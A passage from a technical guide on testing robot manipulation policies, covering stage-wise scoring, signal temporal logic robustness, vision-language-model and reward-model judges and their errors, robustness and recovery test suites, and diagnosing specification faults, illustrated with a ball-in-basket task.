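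In simulation, software can record the stages automatically. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight two-armed tasks. Three policies never succeeded at lifting a tray, but their stage scores ranged from 35% to 48%.

Combining the stages into one score can again hide which stage failed. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) examined a benchmark that awards 100 points for stacking three bowls and returning the arms to their starting position, and 15 points for stacking any two bowls. The VLA π0.5 failed on six of 25 layouts and received 15 points each time. In one of these runs, it stacked all the bowls but did not return its arms. In another, it returned its arms but the bowls had tipped over. Partial credit can reduce the number of rollouts needed to compare policies, but a developer trying to fix a policy needs the result for each stage.

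### Given, When, Then

Many software teams write acceptance tests as short scenarios that both customers and programmers can read. "Given" introduces the starting situation, "When" the action, and "Then" the expected outcome. A program matches each line to a piece of code that checks it. Nguyen, Wrede and Hochgeschwender (2025), in *Automated Behaviour-Driven Acceptance Testing of Robotic Systems*, adapted the format to robots. Rewritten for the ball task, their pick-and-place scenario looks like this:

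```
Given  the green ball is at the near edge of the table
         before the pick starts
When   the arm picks up the green ball and puts it in the basket
Then   the arm does not collide with the basket
         from the start of the pick until the end of the placing
And    the green ball is in the basket
         after the end of the placing
```

The indented lines are the main addition. Gherkin, the usual notation for such scenarios, has no built-in way to state when a condition must hold. Robot tests need this because "the arm holds the ball" should be true after the arm picks up the ball and false once it places it. Checking that condition at the wrong moment would fail a good run, and checking for collisions only at the end would miss one that happened halfway through.

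A developer can reuse the scenario with other objects, surfaces and robots by changing the names in it, but the code that checks the scenario is harder to adapt. For example, a program might decide whether the arm holds an object by measuring the distance between the gripper and the object, and the right limit depends on the shapes of both. Nguyen and colleagues store this knowledge separately from the scenario, so changing the gripper does not require rewriting the test. Their software then generates tests that run in Isaac Sim, a physics simulator.

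Scenarios also depend on one another. If the arm never picked up the ball, testers can't use the failed placement to judge how well the policy places things. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose linking each scenario to a model of the order of the robot's actions.

### Temporal logic and the size of a pass

The checks so far give only a yes or no, so a gripper that clears the table by a millimetre gets the same result as one that clears it by ten centimetres. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express the same kind of timed condition and also measure the margin. An STL formula refers to signals recorded during the run, such as height or force. "Always φ", written □φ, is true if the condition φ holds at every moment of the run, or of a stated interval. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is true if φ holds for at least one moment.

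Each formula also has a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Its size gives the margin. The calculation follows a few rules:

- A comparison such as z > 0.25 has the value z − 0.25.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

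Kress-Gazit and colleagues used STL on a task in which an arm pushes a bowl across a table, preferably without touching the table itself. They wrote the preference as

□((contact > 100) → (z > 0.25))

Here z is the height of the arm's end above the table. A sensor on the arm gives the contact signal, which is about 20 in free air and more than 500 during contact. The formula requires z to exceed 0.25 whenever the arm is touching something.

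"If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the value at each moment is the larger of 100 − contact and z − 0.25. The run's robustness is the smallest of these values. The table shows this calculation for three invented runs.

| Moment | Passing run: contact, z | Value | Failing run: contact, z | Value | Run that misses the bowl: contact, z | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 20, 0.40 | 80 | 20, 0.40 | 80 | 20, 0.40 | 80 |
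| Reaching the bowl | 600, 0.29 | 0.04 | 600, 0.28 | 0.03 | 20, 0.28 | 80 |
| Pushing | 600, 0.27 | 0.02 | 600, 0.22 | −0.03 | 20, 0.22 | 80 |
| Whole run | | 0.02 | | −0.03 | | 80 |

The arm that missed the bowl has by far the highest robustness. It never made contact, so the condition on height never applied, and the run passed even though the arm went as low as in the failing run. The same thing happened on the real robot, where Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested six policies. The policy that missed the bowl most often had robustness values mostly around 80. A developer who ranked the policies by average robustness would probably have put it first.

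Adding "and ◇(contact > 100)" fixes this by also requiring contact. In the run that misses the bowl, the largest value of contact − 100 is −80, so the combined formula has a robustness of −80 and the run fails. The passing run's robustness is still 0.02.

The example also shows that robustness values must be interpreted carefully when a formula mixes signals. The 80 is a difference in sensor readings and the 0.02 is a difference in height, so their average and ratio are meaningless. Because "always" keeps only the value at the worst moment, the result also doesn't show how long a violation lasted.

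### Formulas tied to a simulator's state

On a physical robot, a formula can use only what the sensors measure. A simulator's internal state includes the position of every object and the force at every contact, but a developer still has to find those quantities and connect them to the formula. Mensah and Kress-Gazit released SPECOLA, a tool that does this for nine simulation environments. It lists the available signals, checks that the names in a formula match objects in the scene, and updates the robustness value at every step while the policy runs. It can't use future states, so its version of "always" covers a period that has just ended, such as the past second. Monitoring made the control loop about 18% slower and did not change the robot's actions.

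Mensah and Kress-Gazit rewrote the success conditions of existing benchmarks as formulas and looked at how narrowly runs passed or failed. One task, putting two mugs on two plates, required the centre of each mug to be within 30 millimetres of the centre of its plate. The policy VLA-Adapter passed all 50 runs and π0.5 passed 45. π0.5's five failures each missed the threshold by less than 4 millimetres, with both mugs standing on their plates. If these runs count as successes, the two policies score the same.

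On another task, putting a chocolate pudding in a basket, one policy passed a run by 0.056 millimetres and another failed by 14.9 millimetres, although the pudding ended up in much the same place both times. No threshold can avoid such cases entirely, but developers can use margins close to zero to choose which recordings to watch, which helps when there are hundreds.

A test can also record a pass too early, because benchmarks often end a run as soon as the success condition is true. Mensah and Kress-Gazit repeated 47 successful mug runs by a third policy and let it act for one more second. The mug stayed in place for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one run, the mug touched its plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again. A formula that requires the goal to hold for a full second would reject such runs.

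So far SPECOLA works only in simulation. Real sensors report at different times and with different delays, and a camera system that misjudges the mug's position would produce a wrong robustness value.

### Smoothness, collisions and force

Two runs can satisfy the same criterion but look very different. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measured smoothness in the bowl task with a score called SPARC, which they calculated from the arm's speed before it first touched the bowl. More negative values mean less smooth motion. Two successful runs by the same policy scored −2.72 and −11.13. In the smoother run, the arm reached the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds. In the other, it moved back and forth above the bowl and took 15 seconds.

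Wang and colleagues used jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For gripper positions x recorded at intervals of Δt over T steps, the average jerk is

Jerk = (1/(T − 3)) Σ ‖(xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) / Δt³‖

ACT had the lowest jerk on all eight tasks but the highest success rate on only one. When packing a box, ACT succeeded in 48% of runs and π0.5 in 54%, but ACT had a quarter of the jerk and much shorter paths. Across all the tasks, the policy with the highest success rate came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures.

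Smoothness means little if the robot fails the task. In many of Cowling's rollouts, SmolVLA's arm never left its rest position, so it had no jerk. In the energy-bar comparison, Kress-Gazit and colleagues avoided counting such failures as smooth by calculating smoothness only for successful runs.

Safety conditions need their own counts for a similar reason. If a collision is recorded only as a failed test, a falling pass rate could mean that the arm misses the ball more often or that it hits the basket more often. Wang and colleagues separately count collisions with the surroundings, collisions between parts of the robot, and objects that slip from the gripper. They found that no policy was the safest on every task.

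A separate count can also reveal a problem that the success rate does not show. Mensah and Kress-Gazit tested two policies on turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. The first succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and the second in all 50. But 42 of the first policy's successes and 47 of the second's broke a force limit of 140 newtons, which comes from a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The limit was always broken while a finger was pressing the stove's button.

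Most of these violations were brief, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote a second formula that allows a short peak. The force had to stay below 280 newtons and, if it rose above 140, drop back within half a second. Only 15 and 12 of the successful runs violated this formula, mostly because the robot kept pressing. The developer has to decide which formula is right, based on what the robot might be pressing against.

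### Vision-language models as judges

A person can fill in a rubric for 20 runs but hardly for every checkpoint on every test, so many developers give the recording and the instruction to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of successes and of failures that a judge recognises, so guessing scores 0.50.

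The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best judge's score by about two points, and taking a majority vote of the three best judges gave a similar gain.

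Training a model specifically to detect robot failures did not help outside the model's training data. All five specialised judges scored below the general models they had started from, although two only barely. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but failures made up 79.7% of the runs in that test. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 successes and 30 failures from the same source, it called 58 of the 60 runs failures.

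The stronger judges tended to make the opposite error, calling a run a success when the evidence was unclear. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of them, Gemma-4-31B. In one recording, an apple falls on the way to a bowl and never reappears, yet the model wrote that it could clearly see the apple in the bowl.

Identifying what went wrong is even harder. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), four models classified the outcomes of rollouts by three policies, and their average accuracy ranged from 28% to 52%. Gemini 3.1 misclassified more than half of the rollouts in which the gripper touched nothing as attempted grasps with contact. A developer who relied on such labels would try to fix grasps that never happened.

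Other results are better, usually because the judge had an easier question or had been tuned to the setting. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), models had to choose the better of two videos, and their choices matched the majority of three people up to 82.9% of the time. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on the kind of world-model videos it would later score, and its scores matched people's on 88% of more than 5,000 videos. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 real clips. It recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes, which made it stricter than most of the judges in FailBench.

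### Learned reward models

A learned reward model usually scores how far a task has advanced, and this score could in principle replace a rubric. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators, including recent general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,117 videos of learned policies controlling real robots.

The best evaluators were good at comparing whole runs. When scoring several attempts at the same task, three of these evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time. Choosing at random would have picked out that attempt less than half the time.

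Scores during a run were much less reliable, especially when the robot had a setback. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36% of the setbacks when comparing pairs of images. Some evaluators detected more than half, but more than three quarters of their alarms were false. In one recording, the robot knocks over a shelf of books it has been filling, and two of the nine evaluators shown for that run gave a higher score at the end than before the fall. The general models were better at noticing a dropped object than an object in the wrong place, because a wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction.

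*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness using recordings in which an operator made a mistake and then ignored it, corrected it, or tried and failed to correct it. Even models that tracked forward progress well had trouble recognising a successful recovery.

Researchers often check a reward model by measuring how consistently its score rises with time on successful runs, which can hide these faults. Liang and colleagues point out that a clock would get a perfect result on this measure, even though it can't detect a failure such as a fallen shelf.

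### What a biased judge does to a test suite

A judge's errors change both the pass rate and the differences between policies. If a policy's true success rate is p, and the judge passes a share r of the successes and a share f of the failures, the measured pass rate is

measured rate = r·p + f·(1 − p)

The GPT-5 judge in *OSCAR* passes 66% of real successes (r = 0.66) and 10% of real failures (f = 0.10). With this judge, a policy that really succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 55% of the time, and one that really succeeds 50% of the time would appear to succeed 38% of the time, which reduces the difference between them from 30 points to 17.

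The measured difference is the real difference multiplied by r − f, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.77, about half of the real difference remains. At 0.60, a real difference of 30 points is measured as 6, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

Both r and f depend on what the failures look like, so a developer can't rely on estimates from a few hand-labelled runs to correct later results. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, had a simulated arm put a cube in a shallow tray while a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged the final image from a low front camera. Runs in which the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor counted as failures. When the bottom of the cube was above the tray's rim, the judge passed none of 160 such runs. When it was below the rim, so that the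 rim hid the gap under the cube, the judge passed 148 of 160. The same kind of error is possible in the ball task, where a ball that the gripper is still holding inside the basket also counts as a failure.

A judge can be reliable on one test in a suite and nearly useless on another, and it can become less reliable as the policy improves. Guan and colleagues trained the arm's controller only on runs that the simulator had confirmed as successes, so the judge had no influence on the training.

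| | Untrained controller | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that really succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Runs that ended with the cube still in the gripper above the tray floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the judge passed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Failures of this kind that the judge passed, as a share of all runs | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The judge missed fewer failures overall because there were fewer failures. But it now missed half of them, because a larger share of them were below the rim. This makes the judge less useful than before to a developer who wants to collect the last failures and learn from them.

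It is uncertain how far this carries over to neural policies, because Guan and colleagues used a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings. A good part of the increase, from 31% to 41%, also appeared when they fitted those settings to all runs instead of only the successful ones.

The harm can be greater if the judge also selects the training data. In another of their experiments, an older model, Qwen3-VL-8B, often passed runs that left the cube on the table behind the tray. After the policy was trained on the runs this judge had passed, 15.4% of its final runs ended that way. When the researchers assigned the same number of wrong verdicts in each training round to runs at random, the figure was 1.2%, so random errors did much less damage than errors that repeatedly favoured the same mistake.

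A stricter judge can make the final controller worse. In one stacking experiment, Guan and colleagues raised the score a run needed to pass, and the final success rate fell from 91% to 73%. The higher threshold also rejected many real successes, so the controller had fewer good examples to learn from. Querying the judge again with an image from a second camera worked better, raising the final success rate from 76% to 94% in the experiment with the cube behind the tray.

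None of the evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment, so the developer has to check each test for this problem. In simulation, it is safer to use the simulator's state to decide whether the policy passed. On a real robot, the developer can place a camera where it shows the outcome, and label by hand some of the attempts that the evaluator passed as well as some that it failed. These labels need to be renewed as training continues, because a later checkpoint may fail in ways that the evaluator has not yet been tested on.

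## Which situations to test

Even the ball task allows more arrangements of balls, lamps and cameras than anyone could try, so a developer has to choose a few starting situations. This choice affects how easily the developer can find the cause of a failure. If a policy fails only after someone turns on a lamp, the developer can start by investigating the lighting, whereas a failure in a new room with new objects could have many causes.

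### Repeating the same placements

The simplest suite is a short list of arrangements that the developer restores for every round of testing, as Cowling did with ten placements of the balls. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies that folded a T-shirt with two arms, running each policy five times from each of five starting arrangements of the shirt. Policy A succeeded in 72% of its runs and policy B in 80%, but the starting arrangement mattered much more than the policy. From three of the arrangements, both policies succeeded every time. From the other two, A succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and B in 5 of 10. If the evaluator had laid out the shirt afresh for each run and B had happened to get more of the hard arrangements, A could easily have looked better.

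Fixed placements can also reveal unintended changes. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four arrangements, including all ten runs from two of them. After the laboratory was reorganised, they ran the policy twice more from each arrangement, and it failed all eight times. The researchers suspected that the new surroundings differed too much from those in the training data. Without the earlier results for the same placements, they could have blamed unlucky starting positions.

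They recommend restoring each placement accurately by marking positions on the table or overlaying a saved picture on the live camera image. They also recommend running all the policies being compared in the same session.

### Changing one thing at a time

The light, the background or something else could have caused the eight failures after the reorganisation. To find out which, a developer can take a situation that the policy handles well and change one thing about it.

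*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an early suite built on this principle. A simulated robot moves around a flat workspace and pushes coloured blocks. In each of the eight tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour, all the demonstrations start from the same arrangement. The trained policy is then tested on several variants, most of which randomise one aspect of the scene. The table shows average scores for behaviour cloning with ten demonstrations per task, where 1 is perfect.

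| Variant | What changes | Score | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Nothing | 0.64 | The policy has not learned the task |
| Jitter | The robot and objects shift by up to 5% of the possible range | 0.56 | The policy has memorised a sequence of movements |
| Layout | The robot and objects start anywhere | 0.14 | The policy has learned where things were in the demonstrations |
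| Colour | The blocks have other colours | 0.39 | The policy relies on colour where it should not, or ignores it where it matters |
| Shape | The blocks have other shapes | 0.52 | The policy makes the same mistake with shape |

The policies relied heavily on position. In one task, the robot was supposed to push out the only block whose colour did not match the region around it, but it drove forward in a similar arc wherever it started.

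Separate scores also help a developer judge a fix. When Toyer and colleagues randomly shifted, rotated and recoloured the training images, the jitter score rose from 0.37 to 0.56, but the layout score rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. An average over all the variants would have shown an improvement, but not that layout remained the largest weakness.

Whether a change like the colour variant should alter the robot's behaviour also depends on the task. A block's colour should make no difference when the robot is pushing it into a corner, but it should determine where the block goes when the robot is sorting by colour. The developer therefore has to decide for each test whether the change should affect what the robot does.

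### Changes that should make no difference

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) generates simulated scenes by choosing the objects, their positions, the lighting and the camera angle. The researchers used 18,604 scenes to test seven VLAs released between 2022 and 2024. For the lighting and camera tests, they took the 1,434 runs that had succeeded under normal conditions and repeated each three times with a random change. When they made the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, 61.3% of the repeats succeeded. When they moved the camera by at most 5 centimetres and turned it by at most 5 degrees, only 34.0% succeeded.

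Starting from successful runs makes new failures easier to interpret, but some of the original successes may have been lucky. A developer who copies this design should also repeat the scenes unchanged to see how many failures occur anyway.

The policies in *VLATest* were weak even under normal conditions. The best one at picking up an object succeeded in 34.4% of the scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger policies on variations of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that many policies now complete almost every time. *LIBERO-Plus* has 10,030 variants covering seven factors. The table gives success rates from the paper's initial study for π0, an earlier VLA from the developers of π0.5, and for OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera.

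| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Position of the external camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |

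In the first row, the three policies are within three points of each other. When the external camera moves, OpenVLA-OFT does far better with a wrist camera than without one. Fei and colleagues checked how much policies relied on each view by replacing camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when both views were black, but three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of runs when only the external view was black. A developer could do the same test on a real arm by covering one camera at a time.

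The row for object layout combines two changes, extra objects on the table and a new position for the target. When Fei and colleagues tested them separately, extra objects had little effect on several policies, but moving the target reduced success sharply. This suggests the policies had learned where the target usually was. A developer who saw only the combined figure might have added extra objects to the training scenes, which would not have fixed the problem.

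A policy that handles each change separately may still fail when two occur together. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT and found that the combinations did more harm than would be expected from their separate effects. Single changes are better for finding the cause of a failure, but a suite also needs a few combinations that the robot is likely to meet in use.

The weak points differ between policies and have shifted since 2025. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds on 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus variants, including 96.2% of those that change the arm's starting pose, the hardest factor for OpenVLA-OFT. Camera position and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult for it. Another recent policy, which *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated without extra training on the variants, succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and on 80.03% of the variants. A developer therefore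 has to run these tests on their own policy instead of assuming it has the same weaknesses as earlier ones.

### Changes that should alter the action

Rewording the instruction did fairly little harm to OpenVLA-OFT's performance, which could mean that the policy interpreted the new wording correctly or that its actions didn't depend on the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, and its success rate hardly changed on a group of tasks that involve picking up a particular object. They then changed the target named in the instruction, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, when both were in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and in the runs they examined, the arm still tended to reach for the original object.

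A policy that ignores an input will pass every test in which that input should make no difference. Each of these tests therefore needs a counterpart in which changing the same input should change the action. For example, a test that rewords the instruction is paired with one that names a different object, and a test that changes the background colour is paired with one that changes the target's colour.

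The scene must also give the policy a chance to choose wrongly. In one *VLATest* scene, a policy picked up a Pepsi can that stood alone on the table. When a 7 Up can and a Red Bull can stood beside the Pepsi, the policy picked up the 7 Up. Its success with the Pepsi can alone did not show whether it had connected the word "Pepsi" with the right object.

Tests also need to vary the positions of objects. *Recova* (2026) describes tests in LIBERO-Pro, another extension of LIBERO, in which two objects swap places. A policy that has memorised the target's original position will go there and pick up the wrong object.

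A stricter test removes the target. On the ball task, a policy that has learned to pick up the nearest ball will then put a red one in the basket. Before running the test, the developer has to decide what the arm should do when there is no green ball, because none of the demonstrations show this.

### Disturbing a run

In all the tests described so far, the change happens before the policy starts. A disturbance test changes the scene while the policy is controlling the robot, to see whether the policy can recover. On a real robot, an operator can move the object by hand. *ARSTAG* (2026) includes a recording in which an operator moves a screw during a run, and the policy still picks it up and puts it in a basket. The recordings are selected examples, so they show that the policy can recover but not how often it does.

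A simulator can apply the same kind of disturbance under the same rule in every run. *DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines nine disturbances, including an object that slips in the gripper, an object that tips over and a destination that moves while the arm is carrying something towards it. For each run, the software records separately whether the disturbance happened, whether it had a physical effect and whether the robot completed the task. Without the first two records, a tester could count a run in which the planned slip never happened as a successful recovery.

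Yi and colleagues applied the disturbances to 30 task programs, which are ordinary code with built-in checks and retries, not learned policies. The programs succeeded in all 90 undisturbed runs and in 58.68% of 801 runs with a planned disturbance. That percentage probably overstates how well the programs recovered, because it includes runs in which the disturbance never took effect.

The timing of a disturbance matters for policies that output actions in chunks. If an operator moves the ball just after a chunk begins, the arm will keep moving towards the old position until the chunk ends, about 3.3 seconds later with Cowling's ACT policies. The test has to leave enough time for the arm to finish the chunk and try again. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-RECOVER* that policies recovered less often as chunk length increased from 4 to 32 steps.

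### Starting in the middle of a task

Some policies rarely reach the stage where an operator could disturb a grasp. The developer can test their recovery by starting the rollout at that stage.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 such tests in two simulators for *RoboRecover*. They collected runs that went wrong because a policy made a mistake, or because the researchers added noise to its actions or made a mistake on purpose. Three people marked where each run went off course. In each test, the simulator replays the recorded actions up to that point and then hands control to the policy being tested. Each test is labelled with the stage the policy has to resume: approaching the object, making contact, moving it or placing it.

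A high success rate from normal starting positions did not guarantee good recovery. On LIBERO tasks, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of normal runs but recovered in only 48.00% of recovery tests, while π0.5 succeeded in 94.17% of normal runs and recovered in 64.40% of the tests. Recovery also varied by stage of the task. In another simulator, one policy recovered from a badly positioned arm or object in 86.36% of attempts during the approach and 21.74% during placing.

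These rates come from difficult cases. The researchers removed the easiest situations by keeping only those from which four policies together succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts. A recovery rate of 48% therefore does not mean that the policy fails after half of its mistakes in ordinary use. A policy that uses past images may also behave differently in these tests, because its memory begins at the handover.

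*LIBERO-RECOVER* sorts 2,178 similar situations by how much the robot has to correct. The table shows OpenVLA-OFT's results on one group of tasks.

| What the robot has to do before it can continue | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Repeat the failed action | 56.9% |
| Adjust the action to an object that has moved slightly | 30.8% |
| Restore the object, for example by putting a displaced bowl back in position | 8.9% |
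| Clear away something that blocks the task | 3.9% |

The pattern suggests that the policy can try again but rarely repairs the scene. However, a vision-language model located the failures and assigned the levels, and such models often misidentify what went wrong in a run. Some of the hardest situations may also be impossible to recover from. Human operators recorded recoveries from 413 situations, but the researchers left these out of the final tests.

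### Searching for hard situations

A search program can add situations that no developer thought of by generating many and keeping those in which a policy fails. Another policy may succeed in them, however. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran four policies under the same 600 conditions on LIBERO and compared them in pairs. In 923 of the 3,600 comparisons, one policy succeeded and the other failed, while both failed in only 89. A suite built from one version's failures may therefore be little use for testing the next.

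Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing tests that remain difficult for new policies. It needs a group of trained policies and a program that proposes situations, and it works as follows:

1. The program proposes a situation, for example by randomly altering an earlier one.
2. Every policy in the group attempts it.
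3. If all the policies fail, the situation scores 0. Otherwise its score is the share of policies that fail.
4. The method assigns the situation to a cell in a grid. The cell depends on how much the policies' observations vary and how confident the policies are in their choice of action.
5. The situation enters the suite only if it scores higher than the one already in its cell.

With five policies, a situation that four of them fail scores 0.8, while one that all five fail scores 0. The grid keeps the suite from filling up with near-copies of one hard situation. When Betten and colleagues took the 2,500 highest-scoring situations in one game without the grid, one policy accounted for 91% of the passes. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly among the policies.

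The researchers tested the method on four small Atari-style games, using 15 policies to select the tests and then running the tests on 20 others. A policy failed a test if it lost within ten steps. The researchers started with situations from an existing search tool that looks for the failures of one policy. Depending on the game, the 20 policies failed about 5 to 17 percentage points more often on tests selected using the group of 15 than on tests selected using one policy.

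Checking that a test can be passed is especially important when searching for difficult situations, because impossible ones look like the hardest. In Space Invaders, the 20 policies failed 87.7% of the tests chosen using one policy, but the researchers could confirm only 38.3% of those tests as solvable, and they suspect that many of the rest were impossible. In the ball task, a search over ball positions might put the ball just beyond the arm's reach. Every policy would fail, and the developer would look for a training fault that didn't exist. *VLATest* avoids some of these cases with a handwritten list of impossible combinations, such as putting an apple on top of a ball.

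The rule that at least one policy must pass can discard situations that would reveal a gap in the data, because policies trained on the same demonstrations may all fail where a person could easily succeed. On a real arm, an operator can check whether the task is possible by trying to complete it by remote control from the same starting point.

Using this method on robots would also require more runs. Betten and colleagues fixed all the random numbers in their games, so one attempt per policy gave a definite result, but a robot policy would need several attempts at each test. With 15 policies and thousands of candidate situations, that many runs would be realistic only in simulation.

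### A suite for the ball task

The suite below combines these kinds of test for the green ball and the basket. The distances and angles are examples that a developer would adapt to the robot's surroundings. The two tests that change the instruction apply only to VLAs.

| Situation | Expected behaviour | Fault that a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, with the green ball in the middle of the area that the demonstrations cover | The green ball ends up in the basket | The policy has not learned the task, or the equipment has a fault |
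| The green ball lies partly outside the front camera's view | The green ball ends up in the basket | There are too few demonstrations from this area, or the policy relies too much on the front camera |
| A desk lamp shines on the table from one side | The green ball ends up in the basket | The policy recognises the ball only in familiar light |
| The front camera points 5 degrees to one side | The green ball ends up in the basket | The policy connects positions in the image with fixed arm positions |
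| The gripper starts 5 cm from its usual position | The green ball ends up in the basket | The policy repeats a memorised movement |
| The instruction has the same meaning but new wording | The green ball ends up in the basket | The policy depends on the exact words |
| The instruction asks for a red ball | A red ball ends up in the basket | The policy ignores the instruction |
| The green ball and a red ball exchange places | The green ball ends up in the basket | The policy goes to a position, whatever ball is there |
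| There is no green ball on the table | The arm leaves the red balls alone | The policy picks up any ball |
| The basket stands 10 cm from its usual place | The green ball ends up in the basket | The policy has memorised where to let go |
| An operator uses a stick to move the green ball 5 cm during the approach | The arm goes to the new position and picks up the ball | The policy does not correct its course |
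| An operator knocks the ball out of the gripper on the way to the basket | The arm goes back and picks up the ball | The policy does not notice the loss, or has no examples of a second attempt |
| The rollout starts with the ball in the gripper, above the table | The ball ends up in the basket | The problem lies in carrying or releasing the ball |

The test under normal conditions comes first, because if the policy fails it, failures in the other tests are hard to interpret. For the same reason, the tests of lighting, camera angle and wording should use a ball placement where the policy usually succeeds.

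Developers can predict some failures from the training data. In Cowling's demonstrations, the target is always the green ball, so training a VLA only on them does not teach it to use the instruction. If the robot will never have to fetch anything else, the developer can drop the test with the red ball, but should then not claim that the policy can handle new wording.

Comparing results across tests can narrow down the cause further. Suppose the arm continues to the basket with an empty gripper after losing the ball, but delivers the ball reliably when the rollout starts with the ball already in the gripper. In that case, carrying and releasing work, so the developer can check whether the demonstrations include any second attempts at grasping.

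## Specification problems that behavioural tests reveal

A policy can fail a test because it has not learned its task properly, because the developer set the wrong task, or because the test requires something that nobody asked for. More demonstrations don't fix the last two problems, and they can make the policy better at the wrong thing.

### What the specification consists of

In reinforcement learning, the specification is the reward. It can be as simple as a check that gives 1 if a run completes the task and 0 otherwise.

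Behaviour cloning has no reward, so the developer specifies the task through the recorded demonstrations and, for a VLA, the instruction attached to each one. The points where a recording starts and stops also matter. If the operator in the ball task keeps recording for five seconds after the drop, the policy gets examples of hovering over the basket. If the operator stops before the drop, the policy gets no example of letting go.

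The pass criterion of a behavioural test is a second description of the task, separate from the one used in training. A policy can therefore fail the test because the two descriptions disagree, even if it has faithfully followed the one used in training.

### Four causes of a failed test

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) splits the gap between an expert and a policy that imitates the expert into three errors. There may be too few demonstrations, training may not have found the best policy the network could represent, or no setting of the network's weights may reproduce the expert. The paper calls the third error misspecification, in the statistical sense. For example, a robot without a sense of touch may bring a peg close to a hole but be unable to insert it as a person would. For a developer, this is a lack of capacity, and the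 task description may be correct.

Poor training can look like a lack of capacity. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to place a held brick on top of another. With one network update per simulation step, the arm had made no visible progress after a million steps. With the same task and reward but 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps.

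Besides the three errors, a developer has to consider two other causes, a wrong specification and a fault in the running system. The table gives a follow-up test for each cause, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| Cause | Example on the ball task | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the running system | Someone has knocked the front camera, or its images arrive late | Run an older checkpoint that used to pass from the same placement | The older checkpoint now fails too |
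| Wrong specification | The success check requires the ball to lie in the centre of the basket | An operator steers the arm through the task as the instruction describes it, then repeats it with a deliberate mistake | The check fails the good run or passes the bad one |
| Inadequate data | Few demonstrations start with the ball near the edge of the table | Retrain with 20 extra demonstrations from the failing placement, and separately with 20 from elsewhere | Only the extra demonstrations from the failing placement help |
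| Insufficient capacity | The images are too coarse to show whether the jaws are around the ball | An operator tries the task seeing only the policy's camera images, and the developer trains a larger network on the same data | The operator fails too, or the larger network passes |

The shirt-folding policy of Kress-Gazit and colleagues failed after their laboratory was reorganised. Its weights had not changed, so the cause had to be the equipment or the surroundings. To tell these apart in the ball task, a developer can supplement the first follow-up test by putting the ball where it lay in an old demonstration and replaying the recorded joint movements, which doesn't involve the cameras. If the arm misses the ball, the developer should check the arm's calibration and timing. If it picks the ball up, the cameras or the new surroundings are the likelier cause.

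### When the demonstrations are also the specification

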